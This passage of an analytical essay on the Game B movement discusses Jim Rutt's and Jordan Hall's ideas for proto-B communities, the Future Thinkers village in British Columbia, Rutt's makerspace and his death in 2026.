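### Starting with membranes

Rutt suggested another use for membranes in his 2025 conversation with Edelman on The Jim Rutt Show. Edelman wanted to replace markets and elections, which record people's choices among a few options, with institutions that understand what people value and why. Rutt loved the thinking but said society could not get there in one leap. He suggested starting with membranes whose members chose to govern themselves by Edelman's methods while still living in present society.

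Rutt's model was again the Mennonites, who have their own finance and their own way of deciding whether to allow milking machines on their farms. He noted that the process is not democratic and that different communities reach different answers. He argued that if membranes with a better form of government visibly did well, they could grow until the whole society reached a tipping point. Edelman agreed completely and said his group was already looking for places that had a lot to gain from adopting its ideas early.

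Starting small makes sense because mistakes hurt fewer people. But a method might work inside a membrane partly because the members chose to join, know one another and can expel anyone who abuses it. A country would have none of those advantages, so success in a few communities would be weak evidence that the method could work for everyone.

Rutt also pressed Edelman about bad faith. Edelman imagined AI agents arranging property rentals by telling each other what the people they represented valued, and Rutt expected the renters' agents to lie. Rutt had worked on consumer online services since 1980 and remembered almost no abuse at first, but by 1982 operators had to deal with it aggressively. He said he could not take an idea seriously unless it held up after some thought about how people would exploit it. Edelman answered that many others were working on trust between agents, so he was free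 to look for deals that benefited both sides.

Rutt's plan has a weakness by this test. If people can move easily between proto-Bs, a predator expelled from one community can join another where nobody knows them. Communities could share records of expulsions, similar to the reputation systems that Edelman agreed his agents would need. But those records would also follow a member expelled only for criticising the people in charge.

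## What Game B meant in practice

Rules for admitting and expelling members matter only once somebody founds a community, but many people used the name Game B to mean a loose family of projects or a way of behaving. Rutt and Hall themselves emphasized different things.

### A name with several meanings

The volunteers who wrote the Game B Wiki used the name most broadly. In a passage Rowson quotes in his obituary of Rutt, they call it "a memetic tag that aggregates a myriad of visions, projects and experiments". A memetic tag is a label that spreads from person to person, as the hashtag did. The volunteers deny that Game B is an ideology and compare it to a flag on many hills, with players feeling their way up each one. Used this way, the name succeeds if it helps people doing similar work find each other.

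Hall suggested to Denizen that one could judge whether a project belonged to Game B by taking its principles seriously and following them to their logical conclusion. He thought permaculture would lead all the way to Game B. He didn't think the same of the circular economy, in which manufacturers reuse materials so as to mine less, although any Game B would need one. Rutt agreed, and expected Game A to adopt the circular economy too, because it is a good strategy. The test is less strict than it sounds, since a permaculture farmer could follow the same principles only as far as a profitable organic farm.

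Hall cared more about how people act together than about definitions, which he told Denizen mislead anyone who wants to be done with thinking. He liked how volunteers had made the wiki, by gathering notes and explaining the idea to one another, and considered that closer to Game B than anything they wrote down. He suggested that people start by working out how to use Twitter without being assholes, then form small groups where talking together makes everyone better at conversation.

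Success in this sense would mean that people think and decide better together, which is hard to observe from outside. Hall knew it was also easy to fake. He said social media rewards people who look virtuous, so they learn to imitate virtue and end up fooling themselves, and he worried that this would lead to "performative Game B". His remedy was for people to study their own self-deception, but a group that is fooling itself may also misjudge how well that study is going.

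Rutt often talked about Game B as a range of possible designs. Rowson recalls Rutt calling it the fifth attractor. An attractor is a state that a complex system tends to settle into, and the other four were neofeudalism, neofascism, religious fundamentalism and collapse. Members of the Facebook group argued at length over whether to say "design", "garden" or "grow". Rutt had some sympathy with those who objected to "design", because nobody can predict a civilisation well enough to engineer it.

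Rutt still proposed particular mechanisms. In *Me on Liv Beoree's WinWin Podcast*, he describes one that would require anyone buying bluefish to pay in "bluefish coins" as well as dollars. If a fishery issued coins for only 1,000 fish a year, rich customers could bid up the price of a coin, but no more than 1,000 fish could be sold. Governments that set fishing quotas already limit catches in much the same way, so a good design can be adopted without a new civilisation. Rutt did not say how to choose between a design that makes people happier and one that makes them richer.

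Supporters also disagreed about what Game B would replace. Hall traced Game A to the first large societies. Rutt's post dates it to around 1700, when 650 million people each consumed about a tenth of what people consume now. Their total impact was less than 1% of humanity's today, which implies growth of about 1.5% a year since. In the notes to a 2025 interview, Life Itself reports that Rutt and his host, Rufus Pollock, traced Game A to the Treaty of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement that historians often associate with the rise of sovereign states. If Game B would replace only the last three centuries of economic growth, it could keep cities and written law, but if it would replace everything since the first farmers, it might have to rethink both.

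Finally, Game B could mean a programme for founding communities. Rutt put most effort into this meaning, and it is the easiest to check, because one can see whether families live in such places. The programme leaves nearly all the rules to the founders. Rutt told Denizen that he had always leaned towards practice and Hall towards theory. Hall said he had essentially no connection with the popular movement, and that Rutt knew far more about the proto-B projects.

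One group could fit all of these meanings, but evidence for one is often useless for another. For example, a busy Facebook group was evidence that the label attracted people, but not that 40 households would share a kitchen for ten years.

### People or institutions first

The first Game B group had split over whether to improve people or institutions. Rutt admitted to Denizen that he had been somewhat short-sighted about the people. He came to compare people to Lego bricks, because builders can make more things with better bricks. Hall had been comfortable with institutions and frightened of working on his own emotions. He found the other camp's ideas interesting but the quarrel frustrating.

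Hall's main contribution was the idea of a psychotechnology, a term he took from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. It covers anything people make that changes how minds develop, including writing, accounting, prayer and meditation. Accounting is an institution that also changes how a person thinks, so the line the two camps had been arguing over is hard to draw. Stefanotti, the Denizen host, offered Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert, as an example from the institutional side. She had seen people behave quite differently there from how they behave at home. Rutt mentioned forager bands that sang and danced themselves into trances, and thought that bands with better rituals had held together and beaten their rivals.

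The two men eventually decided that the group had needed both. Rutt later called the process a "coupled spiral" of human capacity and institutional quality. Capable people build a better school, which produces more capable people, who go on to build institutions that can compete with Game A.

The idea of a spiral is sensible, but a spiral can also run downwards, as when poor schools produce people who run schools badly. A new community with little money must still decide whether to start with meditation or a constitution. The first group's history supports starting with the constitution, because its members fell out even though Rutt believed they were all good-hearted.

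Hall's hopes for personal change were more modest than his supplement company might suggest. He wanted to restore the level of ability he thought was common before farming, and he was wary of brain implants. He argued that ordinary humans had already proved stable over the course of evolution, while a small flaw in an implant could have enormous effects. This caution makes sense even though nobody can measure how wise people were 12,000 years ago.

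### Experimenting without a blueprint

Rutt insisted that proto-Bs had no formula. Hall defended this on Denizen, saying that theory should help people "fail interestingly", since practice is expensive and they will get a lot wrong. Euvie Ivanova, who hosts the Future Thinkers podcast with Mike Gilliland, told Rutt in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 018* that when people ask how her planned village will work, she answers that she doesn't know. She chooses not to know because, in her view, a founder who knows exactly what to do is not innovating. Rutt agreed, and quoted Eisenhower's remark that planning is indispensable and plans are useless.

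It is hard to show that a project with no blueprint has failed. Experimenters normally decide what they will measure before they know the answer. Rutt had already set suitable targets for how much food a community should grow and how much less its members should take from the earth. Each proto-B could have chosen its own rules and still reported its progress towards both targets, along with how many families stayed. His request that communities write up what they learned was looser, and would have let each one report only the flattering parts.

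Rutt thought a proto-B community had to meet certain requirements. According to Future Thinkers, his second interview with them covered the minimum features of a proto-B and the need to build failure into the system. He later wrote that "Game B has to work, not just feel good." He thought most hippie communes failed because they had not seriously considered what would power their economy or how they would get what they needed from outside.

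The same difficulty arises when Hall counts his own family as a low-level proto-B. He explained to Denizen that raising children tests almost everything a civilisation needs to do, and that supporters were overlooking this readily available form of practice. He added that he was still very far from being a good enough parent. He also called small online groups that practise good conversation a virtual version of proto-B.

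A household can test ways of raising children, but not how to admit strangers, manage a fund shared by 40 families or expel a member who never does chores. Earlier communities often broke down over such matters.

Some of Rutt's friends wanted Game B to produce something tangible. A reader who commented on Rowson's obituary remembered a roast of Rutt at which people asked what Game B was and said, "It has to be more than a meme." In *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building* (2026), Lydia Laurenson, a writer who met the group in 2013, recalls conversations so abstract that they exasperated her. She took little part in its online forums but kept running into Game B people in many interesting places. Hall could fairly answer that a tidy definition would only have stopped people thinking, but that does not help someone who wants to see a result.

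### The Future Thinkers village

Ivanova and Gilliland set out to build a place that people could visit and live in. Rutt said their plan was very much like a proto-B. The couple had joined the ProtoB incubator, through which Rutt and others were trying to help such projects get started.

They had found 107 acres in a mountain valley in British Columbia, Canada, with an organic farm on about 60% of the land. Part of the site had no zoning, so they hoped to try domes, shipping containers and houses made of hempcrete, a hemp-based building material. About 12 people would live there at first, rising over several years to no more than 50 adults. Newcomers would stay for a few months before anyone decided whether they could remain. Rutt approved of the trial period. He had studied the kibbutzim and concluded that open admission was a catastrophe, while a trial of three months to a year worked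 fairly well.

The most promising part of the plan was a set of clusters with seven to ten homes each. One would be highly communal, another moderately so, and a third would suit people who wanted their own kitchen and plenty of privacy. This would have made a better experiment than Rutt's scattered communities, because all the clusters would have had the same climate, landlord and nearest supermarket. Residents would still have picked their own cluster, so if one was happier than the others, it might have been because it attracted more cheerful people.

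The couple planned to govern the village through a regular meeting in a circle and to add formal rules as it grew. Rutt found this reasonable for a group of fewer than 20, which he said people could manage around a lunch table. But the first Game B group had also let its governance develop as it went along. Twelve people are easier to organise than a hundred, but a village growing towards 50 would probably have had to write its rules during its first serious quarrel.

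Residents would support themselves at first, mostly through online work. Rutt warned that this would limit the village to a fairly elite part of the population. Gilliland replied that far more people live that way than most expect, and Ivanova said that others could come for a few months and work for room and board. Neither answer would have helped the warehouse workers with children whom Rutt hoped to attract to Virginia very much. The village would earn money from short rentals, workshops and retreats, the sort of income Rutt wanted communities to treat as a sideline.

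The couple were trying to raise 2 million Canadian dollars, mostly to buy the land. They asked for loans of $50,000 to $100,000 at 3% annual interest, with repayments starting after five years and no deadline for full repayment. About a third of the money would come from investors who took a share instead. Rutt told them investors would not find the loan terms attractive. He also reckoned buildings would cost at least $100,000 per adult, or $5 million for 50 people, so the money they were seeking would have bought a farm and a few small houses.

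In November and December 2020 they raised enough money to buy the farm, but they never bought it. Future Thinkers' *Smart Village Update* (2021) explains that the asking price was too far above the appraisal, so they withdrew to protect their investors.

On 28 April 2021, Future Thinkers (2021) announced a much larger site with 400 acres, 80 camping spots, a private lake and a golf course. The couple needed another $650,000 by the end of the month. According to Future Thinkers' *Our Story*, they raised just enough in June from family, friends and listeners to buy the property. More than 3,000 visitors came in the first two months. The new owners spent much of their first year learning to repair sewers, drive heavy machinery and deal with wild animals.

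To raise more money, they sold NFTs, digital collectibles whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. They then announced PortalDAO, an online organisation for people building villages, which they described as, among other things, "a bootloader for Game B". They also listed "game B" as a possible name for the village, along with "civium" and "smart village". For the 2023 season, they invited builders and labourers to camp and play golf in return for work.

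In June 2026 the Future Thinkers website still described a community under development at the resort, near Clearwater. The public could book a camping stay or a site for the whole season, but the work exchange was closed. The couple were looking for investors and lenders to help restructure debt and pay for camping domes, a food truck and a mobile sauna. If the 2021 loans had the terms Gilliland described to Rutt, the first repayments would be due in 2026. Second Renaissance's directory entry *Future Thinkers* lists the organisation as active and the village as "to be built".

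Ivanova and Gilliland went beyond planning. They bought land, kept it for five years and brought thousands of people to camp there. The project resembles New Harmony, where the hotel did better than the commune. Its campers went home, and the couple's history of it gives no number of permanent residents and describes no families living by shared rules.

The other communities that Rutt and Hall discussed, including Rutt's settlement for families in Virginia and Hall's Civium, were still proposals when they described them. Rutt used the name Civium alongside proto-B for local communities of roughly Dunbar size. When he invited Hall to explain Civium on Denizen, Hall talked about parenting and online conversation. There is no record that any of these projects produced a working proto-B.

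Rutt did help build one lasting local institution, though he did not present it as Game B. He and a partner founded a makerspace, a workshop with shared tools, in Staunton. They guessed that the region's barns and basements were full of unused machines, and they got 80 or 90% of their equipment free or for very little. After a fire, local people donated replacements. By the time he told Ivanova and Gilliland about it, the workshop was in its third building and filled 6,500 square feet. Its users shared tools without having to share a home or an income, which is much easier to ask of people.

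### After Rutt

Rutt learned in late 2025 that he had brain cancer and was told to expect six to twelve months to live. In Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*, his interviewer describes a call in early March 2026 when Rutt, fiddling with a microphone, mentioned that he was having trouble seeing straight. He asked to keep the illness out of the recording and carried on. The Whirl's *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)* (2026) records that he died at home on 27 May, aged 72.

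Rutt was working on a book about Game B until he died. The reader who remembered the roast had seen part of a series of essays earlier that year, and wrote that they gave the idea a clarity it badly needed. Rutt had been discussing hiring this reader to draw the figures. The reader hoped Rutt's family would release whatever they could, and offered to help as an editor or illustrator. It is unclear whether the essays were chapters of the book. If the essays are published, they may show which meaning of Game B Rutt settled on.

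In her tribute to Rutt, Laurenson recalls that he wrote to her in 2024, when she was a single mother short of money, to offer her a "microgrant". He had an annual budget for helping people in what he called the liminal web, the loose network of writers and podcasters around Game B. He said he lived 3,000 miles away and was too old and arthritic to chase an 18-month-old, but that money might free up some of her time. He asked her to keep the source secret, and she did until he died.

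She contrasts this with most grant-making, which organisations deliberately keep impersonal. She sees benefits in that approach but thinks conventional philanthropy can barely address some important problems, including how little support mothers get. Rutt had followed her writing from a distance for about a decade, and later gave her parenting advice over brunch. A foundation would struggle to copy that kind of help, which also depended on one wealthy man happening to notice her and on a fortune he had made in Game A. Other people helped look after her son in person, which is closer to what Rutt had hoped neighbours in a proto-B would do for each other.
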